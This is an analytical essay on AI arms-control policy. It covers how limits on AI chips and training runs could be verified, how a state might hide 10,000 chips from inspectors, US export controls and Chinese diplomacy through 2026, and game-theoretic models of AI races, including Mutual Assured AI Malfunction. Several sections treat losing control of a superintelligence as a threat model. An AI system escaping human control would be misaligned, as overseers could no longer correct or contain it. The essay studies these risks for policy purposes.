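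Mauricio Baker was more hopeful in his 2023 study of nuclear verification and its lessons for AI. He examined three types of nuclear agreement and concluded that, with enough preparation, verifying rules on large-scale AI development would pose no worse problems than those nuclear inspectors had managed. He advised governments to start with an incomplete system and be ready to close the gaps quickly once they had the political will. The history of seismology supports this advice. In about 1960, without waiting for a treaty, the United States began to set up a network of standard seismic stations that grew to some 125 around the world.

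### How the checks would work

Most proposals begin with a registry of chips. Manufacturers would give every advanced chip an identity number and report who bought it. Owners would report where they installed the chip and when they sold or scrapped it, and inspectors would check a sample of these records against the actual chips. Companies and export officials already keep some of this information, but no international registry combines it. Chips sold before the registry existed would be the hardest to find. To locate them, Scher and colleagues propose combining sales records and mandatory reports with intelligence, measurements of electricity use, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections.

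Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are doing. Training a large model usually requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, whereas a much smaller group can run a finished model. Inspectors could therefore examine the cables and limit the connections between groups of chips. This would not settle every case, because in some newer training methods the model spends much of its time producing answers, which looks a lot like ordinary use.

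Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuous physical access at first. They want engineers to develop tamper-resistant mechanisms inside the chips, so that owners can use the chips for more purposes with fewer inspections. One such mechanism would check a chip's location by having a trusted computer send it a message and time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within ten milliseconds cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres away. Nvidia announced optional software for checking location in December 2025. Some chips can also produce a signed statement of which software they are running. These features help honest customers, but an agreement would need them to withstand a government that owned the chips and could take them apart.

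A stronger proposal would give each signatory a digital key that the others' data centres need to run their chips, so it could halt their AI development by withholding the key. Finke hopes such a system will exist but does not assume it in his own proposal. Such a system would make cheating much less attractive, but it would also let a rival shut down important computers during a crisis, which neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to accept soon.

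Inspectors would also want to confirm what a chip had computed without learning the developer's secrets. In one method, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training and gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of each copy, from which they cannot reconstruct the model. The inspectors later choose a few intervals at random. For each one, a sealed computer that both sides trust starts from the copy saved at the beginning of the interval, repeats that part of the training with the declared data and checks whether it arrives at the next copy. It tells the inspectors only whether the results match.

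Unlike the inspections of the 1960s, these checks could be easy enough to repeat many times. If a developer divides a training run into 1,000 parts and misreports 100 of them, inspectors who repeat three parts will catch the lie about 27 percent of the time. If they repeat 30, they will catch it about 96 percent of the time, using only 3 percent of the original computation. But the method can only check training that the developer has declared. A country could report one run honestly and do another in secret, so inspectors would also have to account for the rest of its chips.

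| Check | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| **Registry** | Company sales records and export licences | An international registry and a count of chips already sold |
| **Inspection** | Ordinary methods of counting and sealing equipment | The right to enter foreign data centres and agreed rules for visits |
| **Mechanisms in chips** | Optional location checks and signed reports on software | Protection against a government that owns the chips |
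| **Confirming a computation** | Published methods and small experiments | A trusted computer and proof that the method works on frontier models |

### Looking for 10,000 hidden chips

Suppose that the United States and China have signed the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, and one secretly keeps 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips in one building. The chips would have cost about $310 million at the 2025 price. If each performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, together they would pass the treaty's upper limit of 10^24 operations in about three days.

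The other country might first notice that chips were missing from the registry. But if the cheating country owned a million such chips and its records were wrong by 1 percent, honest mistakes alone could account for 10,000 missing ones. Investigators would have to look for other signs, such as a buyer that no longer exists or a data centre with fewer chips than it had bought.

The building would use about 14 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment, roughly as much as 12,000 American homes. An electricity company could notice the demand. Almost all of the electricity would become heat, and a satellite might detect the warm exhaust from what was supposed to be a warehouse. A careful government would therefore put the chips inside a factory that already used a lot of power. A large aluminium smelter uses several hundred megawatts, so another 14 would hardly stand out. The government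 could also hide the chips in a registered data centre and report fewer than it held.

People might be a better source of evidence than satellites. The project would need engineers, electricians and someone to buy replacement parts, and one of them might disclose it. Inspectors could then ask to visit at short notice. The chips would fill about 1,250 servers weighing some 130 kilograms each, which would be hard to remove overnight. But if the host delayed the visit for two weeks, it could finish the forbidden training, copy the model and clear the room. An underground nuclear test, by contrast, would leave radioactive rock that inspectors could drill for afterward.

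The government could instead divide the chips among 625 sites with 16 chips each, the most the draft allows in one place outside a monitored data centre. Each site would use about 22 kilowatts, too little to attract attention. Training would be slower because the chips would have to exchange results over ordinary networks, and more people would know about the project. Still, in 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a fairly small language model on computers on three continents, so distance doesn't make such work impossible.

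Nitze had asked how much a country could learn from explosions too small to detect, and an AI treaty raises the same question about small training runs. With the 10,000 chips, the government could quickly exceed the treaty's limit, but a training run 100 times larger would take more than nine months. Finishing that run in one month would require about 100,000 chips and 140 megawatts, which would be much harder to hide. The existing methods therefore have a fair chance of finding a secret project on that scale, but they could easily miss a small one.

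## The American policy of winning and the Chinese call for common security, 2022 to 2026

Neither the United States nor China has agreed to let the other count its AI chips. Since 2022 the American government has tried to limit how many advanced chips China gets, while Chinese leaders have condemned zero-sum thinking and called for common security. Both governments also act in ways that are hard to reconcile with their own documents.

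### What the American controls deny China

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States could no longer be content to stay a couple of generations ahead in certain technologies and had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible". Officials cited this speech when explaining the chip controls they announced on 7 October, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022).

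Under these controls, companies need a licence to sell China advanced AI chips, parts for supercomputers, or tools for making advanced chips. Americans also need one to help certain Chinese chip factories. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave military and human rights reasons in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), saying China could use the chips to design weapons, speed up military decisions and watch its own citizens. But the controls also cover civilian buyers, since a bank, a university and an army can all use the same chip.

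The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it was both powerful and able to exchange data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia made versions with slower links for China. In October 2023 officials replaced the link-speed test with one based on performance density, or processing power per unit area of silicon. They also extended the licence requirement to some 43 countries to stop resale, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. In December 2024 they restricted high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI processors, and added 140 organisations to a list of restricted buyers. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* notes that the new rules could apply to a chipmaking tool built entirely outside the United States if it contained an American chip.

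In its last week, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into tiers and controlled the weights of advanced models. The Trump administration never enforced it.

Trump's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025 under a title beginning "Winning the Race", included his call for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan would remove rules that slow American developers, speed up the building of data centres and power plants, and sell American AI to friendly countries. To keep China behind, it proposes chips that can report their location, new controls on the components of chipmaking tools, and efforts to counter Chinese influence in international standards bodies. It also calls for the government to test frontier models for national security risks and fund research on controlling AI. The plan therefore addresses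 some of AI's dangers, but it leaves that work to Americans and their allies and does not propose limits that China would share.

### Selling chips to a rival

The plan left open whether the United States should sell China any AI chips. In 2025 Trump blocked sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, and then allowed them in return for a share of the revenue. On 8 December he said China could also buy the much stronger H200, for a 25 percent fee.

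The detailed terms are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January. Officials now consider applications for chips up to about the level of the H200 case by case, which they would normally have refused before. The exporter must show that the sale will not delay orders from American customers. An independent laboratory in the United States tests a sample of the chips, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses them remotely. Total shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.

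This cap puts Grieco's argument about relative gains into regulation by allowing a sale to China only if the United States gets at least twice as many of the chips. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could ship 500,000 to China. The overall gap would be wider, because Americans can also buy newer chips that China can't.

Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The idea is that Chinese developers who rely on Nvidia's chips and software have less reason to switch to Huawei's. American policy has thus tried to win in two ways, by keeping China short of computing power and by keeping it dependent on American suppliers. Chip sales increase that dependence but also give China more computing power.

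### The rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could avoid some of the controls by renting chips in other countries. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from rented foreign data centres and another 7 percent from smuggled chips, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026).

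The rule of 16 November 2026 requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre in the world that gives a company from China, Russia, Iran or another restricted country more than a set amount of computing power. Officials measure this power as total processing performance, which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on eight-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. The limit is 12 million, or roughly 750 H100s. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* gives the limit as about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. Both figures can be right, because one of the newer chips scores more than twice as high as the H100.

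At the speed assumed in the last section's example, 750 H100s would need about 39 days to reach the upper limit in the draft treaty to halt AI. A training run 100 times larger would take more than ten years. The rule therefore lets Chinese companies rent enough computing power to train modest models but not frontier ones, unless they spread the work over data centres that officials don't regard as linked.

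The rule can also apply to chips already in place. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre already serving Chinese companies above the limit has 90 days to get a licence, and that an owner who starts doing so later needs permission first. This greatly extends American authority. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the same bureau had earlier advised that providing computing power was a service outside its export rules. A company might therefore challenge the rule in court.

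| Measure | What it restricts or allows | Whom it affects |
|---|---|---|
| **October 2022** | Restricts advanced AI chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking tools | Buyers in China |
| **October 2023** | Restricts weaker chips and more tools | China and countries that might resell to it |
| **December 2024** | Restricts high-bandwidth memory and more tools | China, including 140 newly listed organisations |
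| **January 2026** | Allows some sales of chips up to about the level of the H200 | Approved buyers in China and Macau |
| **November 2026** | Restricts large amounts of rented computing power | Chinese companies anywhere, and those of other restricted countries |

The rule also formally ended the Diffusion Rule. American officials now restrict chips more tightly than before, but they have given up the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights, the part of an AI system that is easiest to copy.

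The rule also affected friendly countries. The licence requirement for Singapore came a day after Singapore and the United Arab Emirates had signed the San Francisco Declaration. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule also sets a licence requirement for the Emirates, with exceptions for approved companies.

Three days after announcing the rule, Trump rejected "globalist regulation" in Shenzhen and opposed "anything to control or stifle SI", Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026) reported. He has often argued that international rules could hold the United States back in its race with China, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026). Taken literally, his statement would rule out any treaty limiting AI development. But he had agreed with Xi in September to set up a channel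 for urgent messages about AI incidents, so he seems to object mainly to international bodies with power over American companies.

### The case for a lead

The military argument for a lead in AI starts from how widely armed forces can use it. *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), published by the Washington research institute CNAS, points out that states use nuclear weapons almost only for deterrence, while AI can improve everything from supply to targeting. This is a good answer to people who think nuclear deterrence makes a lead useless, because a country that would never start a nuclear war might still use better AI in a blockade or a fight over an island.

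The technology investor Charles Ferguson (2026) gives a more concrete version of this argument in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*. He argues that only AI-controlled defences could stop an attack by 10,000 AI-controlled drones, because people react too slowly. He also thinks AI favours large countries over small ones, because running such forces takes big data centres and enormous production.

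But his evidence weakens the case for putting chips first, because a country with the best models and too few drones might not win the kind of war he describes. He lists drone factories, combat data and a military willing to change, as well as AI itself. In December 2025 the American military planned to produce 300,000 drones by 2027. Ukraine expected to make about 10 million in 2026, and Chinese manufacturers 8 million to 15 million.

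CNAS is more concerned about what an authoritarian government would do with a lead. It describes a Chinese industry that sells surveillance and censorship tools at home and abroad, and fears that even near-equality with China would start a "race to the bottom" in ethical standards. It therefore wants "decisive technical superiority". Chip controls are a blunt way to deal with this real danger, because a camera network that recognises faces doesn't need frontier chips. CNAS itself also complains that some American companies abroad support authoritarian technology.

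A lead could also allow time for safety work, as Amodei has argued. CNAS adds that China's safety culture is poor, so spreading American AI might reduce the danger more than a limited agreement would. But a lead allows time for safety work only if the leader slows down. Amodei suggested using a quarter of a two-year lead this way, and a quarter of a seven-month lead would be less than two months. The Action Plan does not say whether or when the United States should slow down.

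### Objections and replies

Critics of the controls often say that they help China build its own chip industry. After the November rule, shares in the Chinese AI developers Minimax and Z.AI fell by more than 6 percent, while shares in the chipmaker Semiconductor Manufacturing International rose by as much as 9 percent. Investors evidently expected the rule to hurt Chinese companies that use chips and help those that make them. One day's trading is weak evidence about the long run, but it suggests that critics and supporters of the controls can both be right, at different times.

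Supporters of the controls can answer that China wanted its own chips anyway. It set up a national chip fund in 2014, eight years before the first broad controls, and kept pursuing that policy when Washington relaxed the controls. Beijing effectively stopped purchases of the H20 in August 2025, and in January 2026 customs officers told agents that the H200 could not enter the country, according to TradingPedia's *China Moves to Halt Nvidia H200 Shipments Amid Intensifying Chip Tensions* (2026). Unnamed sources told reporters that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s at about $27,000 each, or about $54 billion in total. The companies probably would not have ordered so many if Chinese chips had been as good.

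The orders support the claim that controls hurt China now, and Beijing's import ban supports the claim that selling chips won't stop its drive for independence. Together they weaken Nvidia's argument that sales would keep China dependent, though a steady supply over several years might have had more effect than a permission Washington could withdraw at any time.

Another objection is that a lead of a few months is too short to matter. The reply is that the United States leads by much more in computing power than in test scores, and could use that computing advantage to gain a longer lead if it closed the gaps in its controls. This is possible, but Charles Ferguson thinks the controls have already failed, largely because American and European companies undermined them. He has investments in Nvidia and many AI companies, so his pessimism about controls may serve his financial interests, although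 he blames the industry for their failure. The atomic precedent is also discouraging, since the United States had a monopoly on the bomb for four years and got no agreement on controlling it.

The objection that a lead provokes the rival follows from the security dilemma. American officials describe the controls as protection against a stronger Chinese military, but to Beijing they look like an attempt to keep the whole country poorer and weaker. Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council told The Business Times that export controls upset Chinese leaders more than almost anything except perhaps Taiwan. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures after the November rule, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*.

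Yet the rule did not stop the two presidents from meeting that week. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that they shared a brief hug and that Xi spoke of the need to manage differences. China's strongest means of retaliation so far has been its control of rare earths, which other countries need for magnets and electronics. The two governments have had a tacit bargain in which Washington holds off on new technology limits and China keeps exporting the minerals. So the controls have damaged relations without ending them, though China's slower response, building an AI industry that does not need American chips, may matter more in the end.

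Some people would trade the controls for an AI safety treaty. Charles Ferguson rejects this because he thinks software is too easy to hide for either side to verify such a treaty. His argument is persuasive for drone software, but less so for very large training runs. If he is wrong about those, the controls might be more useful in bargaining than as a permanent barrier.

### What Chinese documents ask for

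Xi proposed the Global Security Initiative on 21 April 2022, two months after Russia invaded Ukraine. He asked countries to reject bloc confrontation and pursue "common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable" security, a formula he had used since 2014. He also endorsed "indivisible security", the idea that no state should make itself safer by making others less safe.

Indivisible security sounds almost the same as common security, the doctrine under which Palme asked both sides for restraint, but governments can use it differently. Shortly before invading Ukraine, Russia cited indivisible security to demand that NATO pull back from Russia's borders. A government that applies the principle only to its rival's conduct can complain without taking on any duty itself.

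In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China applied similar ideas to AI. It opposed "exclusive groups" that keep other countries from developing the technology, as well as unilateral measures that disrupt the supply of chips. It also asked the major powers to be prudent with military AI. On 26 July 2025, China published its own plan, which described AI as "an international public good", according to Xinhua's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Trump's Action Plan, published three days earlier, also explained how AI should spread, but in terms of dominance rather than sharing.

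*China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, a government white paper published by the State Council Information Office in November 2025, contains the most direct statement about military competition. It says that China "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race". The white paper calls for people to keep control of all weapons systems and take final responsibility for them. It also rejects the "discriminatory and exclusive rules" of "certain country blocs".

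Xi himself used the phrase "common security" in his speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. In the speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), he called on governments to keep AI "always under human control" and to refine their measures against losing that control. In the same passage, he asked them to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" and placing one country's security above that of others. Chinese officials use nearly the same words about American export controls. Xi therefore combined a warning about a danger to everyone with a complaint about a disadvantage to China, and a listener could agree with the warning without accepting the complaint.

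None of these documents offers foreign inspectors access to Chinese data centres or military AI programmes. China can accept the idea of inspection in other fields. In May 2025 it joined Russia in asking for an effective way to verify compliance with the treaty banning biological weapons. The United States had rejected a draft protocol for this in 2001.

### Where Russia stands

That request comes from the *Joint Statement by the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2025), which the two governments issued in Moscow on 8 May. They asked nuclear powers to reject "Cold War mentality and zero-sum games", and they criticised American plans for missile defence as a search for "absolute strategic security". Their criticism of missile defence is serious, because Jervis also counted the defence of cities as offensive.

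But the two governments named only American and allied conduct. They did not discuss Russia's war in Ukraine or the growth of China's nuclear arsenal, which independent researchers then put at about 600 warheads. They said little about AI beyond agreeing to cooperate further on its military uses, with each other and in the long-running United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. Russia has resisted new law on these weapons, and in December 2024 it was one of only three countries to vote against a General Assembly resolution on them.

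Putin has also expressed the zero-sum view, in a remark quoted by CNAS that whoever leads in AI "will be the ruler of the world". Russia is unlikely to lead. Charles Ferguson judges that it lags badly in everything from chips to models, and notes that about a million people, many of them highly educated, left within months of the invasion of Ukraine. As a weak competitor, Russia has good reason to support rules that restrain the leaders. It can offer China diplomatic support and battlefield experience, but not much technology.

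### Conduct on both sides

Whether the white paper's denial of an arms race holds depends on how the term is defined. In the same sentence, the white paper says that China is advancing its "military intelligence", meaning its forces' use of AI, in line with "global military revolution trends". A state that improves its weapons because its rivals are improving theirs is behaving as the security dilemma predicts. Researchers at Georgetown University examined 343 Chinese military contracts for AI equipment from 2020 and estimated that China's armed forces spent more than $1.6 billion a year on it, perhaps about as much as the American military.

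More recent figures are hard to find because China publishes little. The white paper describes Chinese openness in space, such as launch sites the public can visit, but its passage on military AI names no weapon and gives no budget. At a 2024 conference in Seoul, about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed guidelines for military AI, but China did not.

China has also treated computing power as something to control rather than share. In July 2026, six months after the new American policy began, AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) quoted Kessler as saying that there had been only "minimal exports" to China. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that Beijing let some chips in that August, but that Chinese companies had to keep most of the chips that the United States allowed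 them outside the mainland. By November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reported that Nvidia then stopped shipping the licensed chips without explaining why. Chinese diplomats protested against American limits on chips while their own government kept out chips that the Americans had approved.

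American conduct has been inconsistent in another way. A government convinced that AI would decide the military balance would not normally approve sales of good chips to its rival in return for a 25 percent fee. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed his staff to approve these sales faster. Yet the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule that the Commerce Department issued. Trump told reporters that there were "two different views" in his administration, one friendlier to China and one more ready for a confrontation, and that both were acceptable.

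Trump's government has also done more about safety than its talk of winning suggests. Trump agreed to the incident channel, and in September 2026 he signed a voluntary accord with six American technology companies on internal controls and outside audits. These steps are modest, and the companies face no legal penalty for ignoring the accord. Still, the steps show that American officials accept some shared interest with China.

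### Whether China means it

There is decent evidence that Chinese leaders worry about the dangers of AI itself. China founded a national AI safety institute in June 2025, and one of the institute's leaders, the computer scientist Andrew Yao, has warned of "existential risks". MIRI also quotes Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that "reckless competition" among countries was an obvious danger that people were ignoring. The Chinese government also has its own reasons to fear software that nobody controls, because it places a high value on control.

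Good evidence also suggests that China's call for common security is partly tactical. The principles China recommends would remove the restrictions that hurt it most, and they appeal to developing countries that resent American dominance. CNAS argues that Washington's focus on catastrophe has helped Beijing present itself as the more generous partner. Chinese state media are fairly open about the connection between diplomacy and power. Global Times' *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* describes "strength at home" as the foundation for China's work on governance, and cites a Chinese AI model and a count of patents as examples.

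China's behaviour where it has the advantage is probably a better guide than its speeches. It dominates the supply of rare earths and has restricted exports to put pressure on the United States. That looks a lot like the "unilateral coercive measures" it condemns in AI. If China led in chips, it might defend export controls while the United States objected to blocs.

Both readings are probably right, and the tactical one does not make agreement impossible. The Soviet Union dropped its objections to spy satellites only once it had its own to protect. China may likewise talk most about common security while it is behind, and American officials who expect this have a reason to discount what it says. Chinese leaders could make their words more credible by giving something up, for example by disclosing how many advanced chips their military uses or inviting foreign experts to check a large training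 run. Neither step would require trusting the United States, although Chinese leaders would reasonably ask the Americans to take the same steps.

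## Whether racing, or threatening sabotage, makes a state safer

Neither Washington nor Beijing will give up much if it thinks racing would make it safer. Whether racing is safer depends on how much a state values winning, how much it fears a disaster, and what it expects its rival to do. Several researchers have built mathematical models of this choice, and a small example with invented numbers shows how most of these models work.

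### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates. Two states each value winning a race to superintelligence at 100, sharing the lead at 50 and losing at 0. If there is an AI disaster, neither gets a prize and each suffers harm valued at D. The chance of a disaster is 5 percent if both hold back, 15 percent if one races and 20 percent if both race. A state that races alone always wins, and if both race, each has an even chance of winning.

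If both states hold back, each has a 95 percent chance of a shared lead, for an expected gain of 47.5, and a 5 percent chance of losing D in a disaster. A state that races alone has an 85 percent chance of gaining 100 and a 15 percent chance of losing D. Its rival gains nothing if the race ends safely and also loses D if it doesn't. If both race, each has a 40 percent chance of winning safely and a 20 percent chance of losing D.

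| A state's expected payoff | Its rival holds back | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **It holds back** | 47.5 − 0.05D | −0.15D |
| **It races** | 85 − 0.15D | 40 − 0.2D |

Against a rival that holds back, a state does better by racing if 85 − 0.15D is more than 47.5 − 0.05D, which is true when D is below 375. Against a rival that races, it does better by racing if 40 − 0.2D is more than −0.15D, which is true when D is below 800.

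So if D is below 375, the two states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Between 375 and 800, they are in a stag hunt, where mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable. Above 800, a state should hold back even if its rival races, because the added danger of joining in would outweigh the chance of winning.

In the middle range of D, whether a state should hold back depends on how sure it is that its rival will too. It needs to be at least 89 percent sure if D is 400, 55 percent if D is 500, and 13 percent if D is 700. Inspectors with only a fair chance of catching a cheat might therefore be good enough for governments that greatly fear a disaster, but useless for those that fear it a little less.

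The likelihood of disaster matters as much as its size. If all three chances were half as large, the two thresholds would rise to 875 and 1,800. Two governments could therefore agree about how bad a disaster would be but disagree about whether to race, because they estimate its likelihood differently.

Suppose a state values losing at −100 because it expects its rival to dominate it. The upper threshold rises from 800 to 1,700, so the state is much less willing to hold back alone. But the lower threshold stays at 375, because the value of losing doesn't affect the choice between keeping a bargain and breaking it to win. Fear of Chinese dominance therefore gives the United States a good reason to reject one-sided restraint, but not to reject an agreement that both sides would keep.

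### What the published models add

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Its AI works as intended with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

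The teams also have a level of "enmity", from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The highest enmity therefore corresponds to setting D at zero in the example above, which helps explain why these teams take large risks.

Knowing how skilled the teams are can also make the race more dangerous. For two teams with the highest enmity, whose skill can vary by twice as much as their safety, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give no risk of disaster if neither team knows anyone's skill, including its own. The risk is 33 percent if each knows only its own skill and 42 percent if each knows both. A team that can't tell where it stands gains little from a small cut in safety. But when two teams know they are close, the leader has to cut safety until its rival no longer finds it worthwhile to compete.

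This result depends on the values assumed in the model. With half the enmity and half the range of skill, the risk is 56 percent if teams know only their own skill and 42 percent if they know everything. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that public information was usually safer than private information. Rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less, while those who learn that they are close cut safety drastically. In their model, the second effect outweighs the first only when a small lead greatly increases the chance of victory. The case for keeping AI progress secret is therefore weak, especially since an agreement would need some openness.

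Adding competitors is more clearly dangerous. In the first case, going from two teams to five raises the risk under complete ignorance from zero to 60 percent. If the teams are companies, a government could reduce the danger by restraining its own developers, whatever its foreign rival does.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models when states would pause rather than race to build superintelligence. It assumes that pausing removes the risk of disaster and that a state that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of causing one. If the states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about how to build superintelligence, a mutual pause becomes stable in the model once the harm from a disaster is about 1.6 times the value of winning safely. At about 8.9 times that value, pausing makes sense even if the other state keeps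 racing. Doubling the uncertainty lowers these thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting back on safety is then less likely to decide the race.

When one state is ahead, it may pause while the laggard races. Suppose the leader would win nine times out of ten if both were equally careful. With the same low uncertainty, it should pause, whatever its rival does, once the harm from a disaster is about as large as the benefit of winning. The laggard would pause too only if the harm were about 3.7 times the benefit, because racing gives it a much better chance of winning.

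*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, a behavioural study from July 2026, offers a little experimental support for this. Participants in a simplified race were more likely to choose the unsafe option when they lagged, and they also responded to what their opponents had just done. Governments may not behave like people playing a game, but the result suggests that China might become less careful if it falls further behind, a risk that supporters of American policy rarely consider.

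Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, are more reassuring about some laggards. In their model, a laggard that is weak, or only a moderate rival of the leader, doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. They contrast this with races between bitter enemies. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, suggest that the laggard give up one kind of technology in return for the leader sharing other discoveries, much as countries without the bomb got reactors under Atoms for Peace. When the rewards of leading are high, this exchange works only if the gap between the rivals is within a certain range.

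Nobody can measure how much harm a disaster would do, so these models can't show which game the United States and China are playing. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly expect the harm to be severe. They cite public letters, the safety summits of 2023 and 2024, and President Biden's order on safety tests. This is weak evidence about present American policy, since Trump has revoked that order. Two of the seven authors also work at the Future of Life Institute, which wants a ban on superintelligence. That doesn't affect the algebra, but it could have influenced the group's judgment that a moratorium may be closer than people assume.

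### Whether the case for racing defeats itself

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) avoids estimating the danger by starting from what supporters of a race already believe. They assume that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear-armed rival, and that governments understand this. If these assumptions are right, a race is very dangerous.

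A rival that expected to lose everything might attack before the project was finished. Katzke and Futerman think the United States could avoid this only if China didn't understand what superintelligence could do, couldn't detect the project, or expected to win. But if China didn't understand what superintelligence could do, it wouldn't be racing, and a project of this size would be very hard to hide. If China expected to win, the race would be so close that neither side would have time for safety.

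The other dangers would remain even without a war. An AI that improved fast enough to overwhelm every rival would give researchers little time to learn how to control it. If they did learn to control it, the few people in charge of it could overpower Congress and the courts as easily as they could overpower China.

The two authors conclude that the race is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They value mutual restraint at 10, racing alone at 2, mutual racing at 1 and holding back alone at 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. This supports their claim that verification could be far from perfect and still be enough. But they chose the numbers to illustrate the game, and a government that valued racing alone at 12 would face a prisoner's dilemma.

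They also describe a state that would race knowing the risk. Suppose the United States saw a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China would build one if the United States held back. If it thought Chinese dominance was as bad as losing control, it would build its own anyway. An agreement has to lower the 20 percent figure by giving Washington good reason to believe that China will hold back too.

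Their argument is strong against someone who wants a crash programme to reach superintelligence first, but much weaker against someone who expects AI to bring gradual advantages, such as better drones and faster factories. They accept this, and say that a country can seek a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. However, a rival may not see the difference. They think a superintelligence project would stand out because of its size, but the largest data centres also serve ordinary customers.

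Most of the models also treat a country as a single player making one choice. Roussel and colleagues admit that real states can respond to each other over time, that more than two might compete, and that the loser could still build its own superintelligence. They also mention elections. A president who expects to leave office in two years may care more about losing the lead than about a disaster ten years later. Company owners, too, have reason to race, because they collect much of the profit from winning while everyone shares the harm from a disaster. A race can therefore continue even if it is against both countries' interests.

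### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, published a different answer with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI and had bought the "AI War" advertisement weeks earlier. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) agree that a bid for superintelligence would tempt rivals to attack, but they think the threat of attack could keep the peace. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which each side's ability to retaliate deters the other from a nuclear attack.

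*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that if one state were about to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, its rivals would be in danger whether it kept control of the AI or lost it. They would therefore rather sabotage the project than let it finish, and a state that expects this has little reason to start. The rivals' options range from spying, through covert and open cyberattacks, to physical strikes on data centres, though the paper argues that strikes are probably unnecessary. It also argues that this standoff already exists and that governments mainly need to recognise it.

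They don't trust voluntary restraint, because they expect frightened officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind. By contrast, they report that Arthur Compton, a physicist on the wartime bomb project, would accept at most a three in a million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. The 15 percent in Roussel and colleagues' model is 50,000 times as high.

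The trigger for sabotage is hard to define because progress in AI gives outsiders no signal as clear as a bomb test. Hendrycks and colleagues consider fully automatic AI research the most dangerous step, but a rival could easily mistake ordinary work for it, or notice it too late. They reply that states can use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, which would distinguish dangerous projects from consumer services. This is sensible, but rivals who let inspectors into their data centres have already done much of what a treaty would require, and MAIM was supposed to work without long negotiations.

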